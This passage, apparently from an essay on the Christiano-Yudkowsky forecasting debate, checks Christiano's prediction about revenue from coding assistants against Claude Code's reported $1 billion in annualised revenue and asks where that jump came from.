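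Christiano was less accurate about coding assistants. OpenAI had just released Codex, an early coding model, and he suggested that its value might start below $10 million a year and double annually. Even starting from $10 million, it would take more than six years to reach $1 billion at that rate. In late 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would bet on something lightly regulated like Codex. The jump was larger than Christiano had suggested, but it didn't come from an obscure group with a method nobody else had considered. OpenAI, Google and several startups were already selling coding tools and could see what the market was worth.
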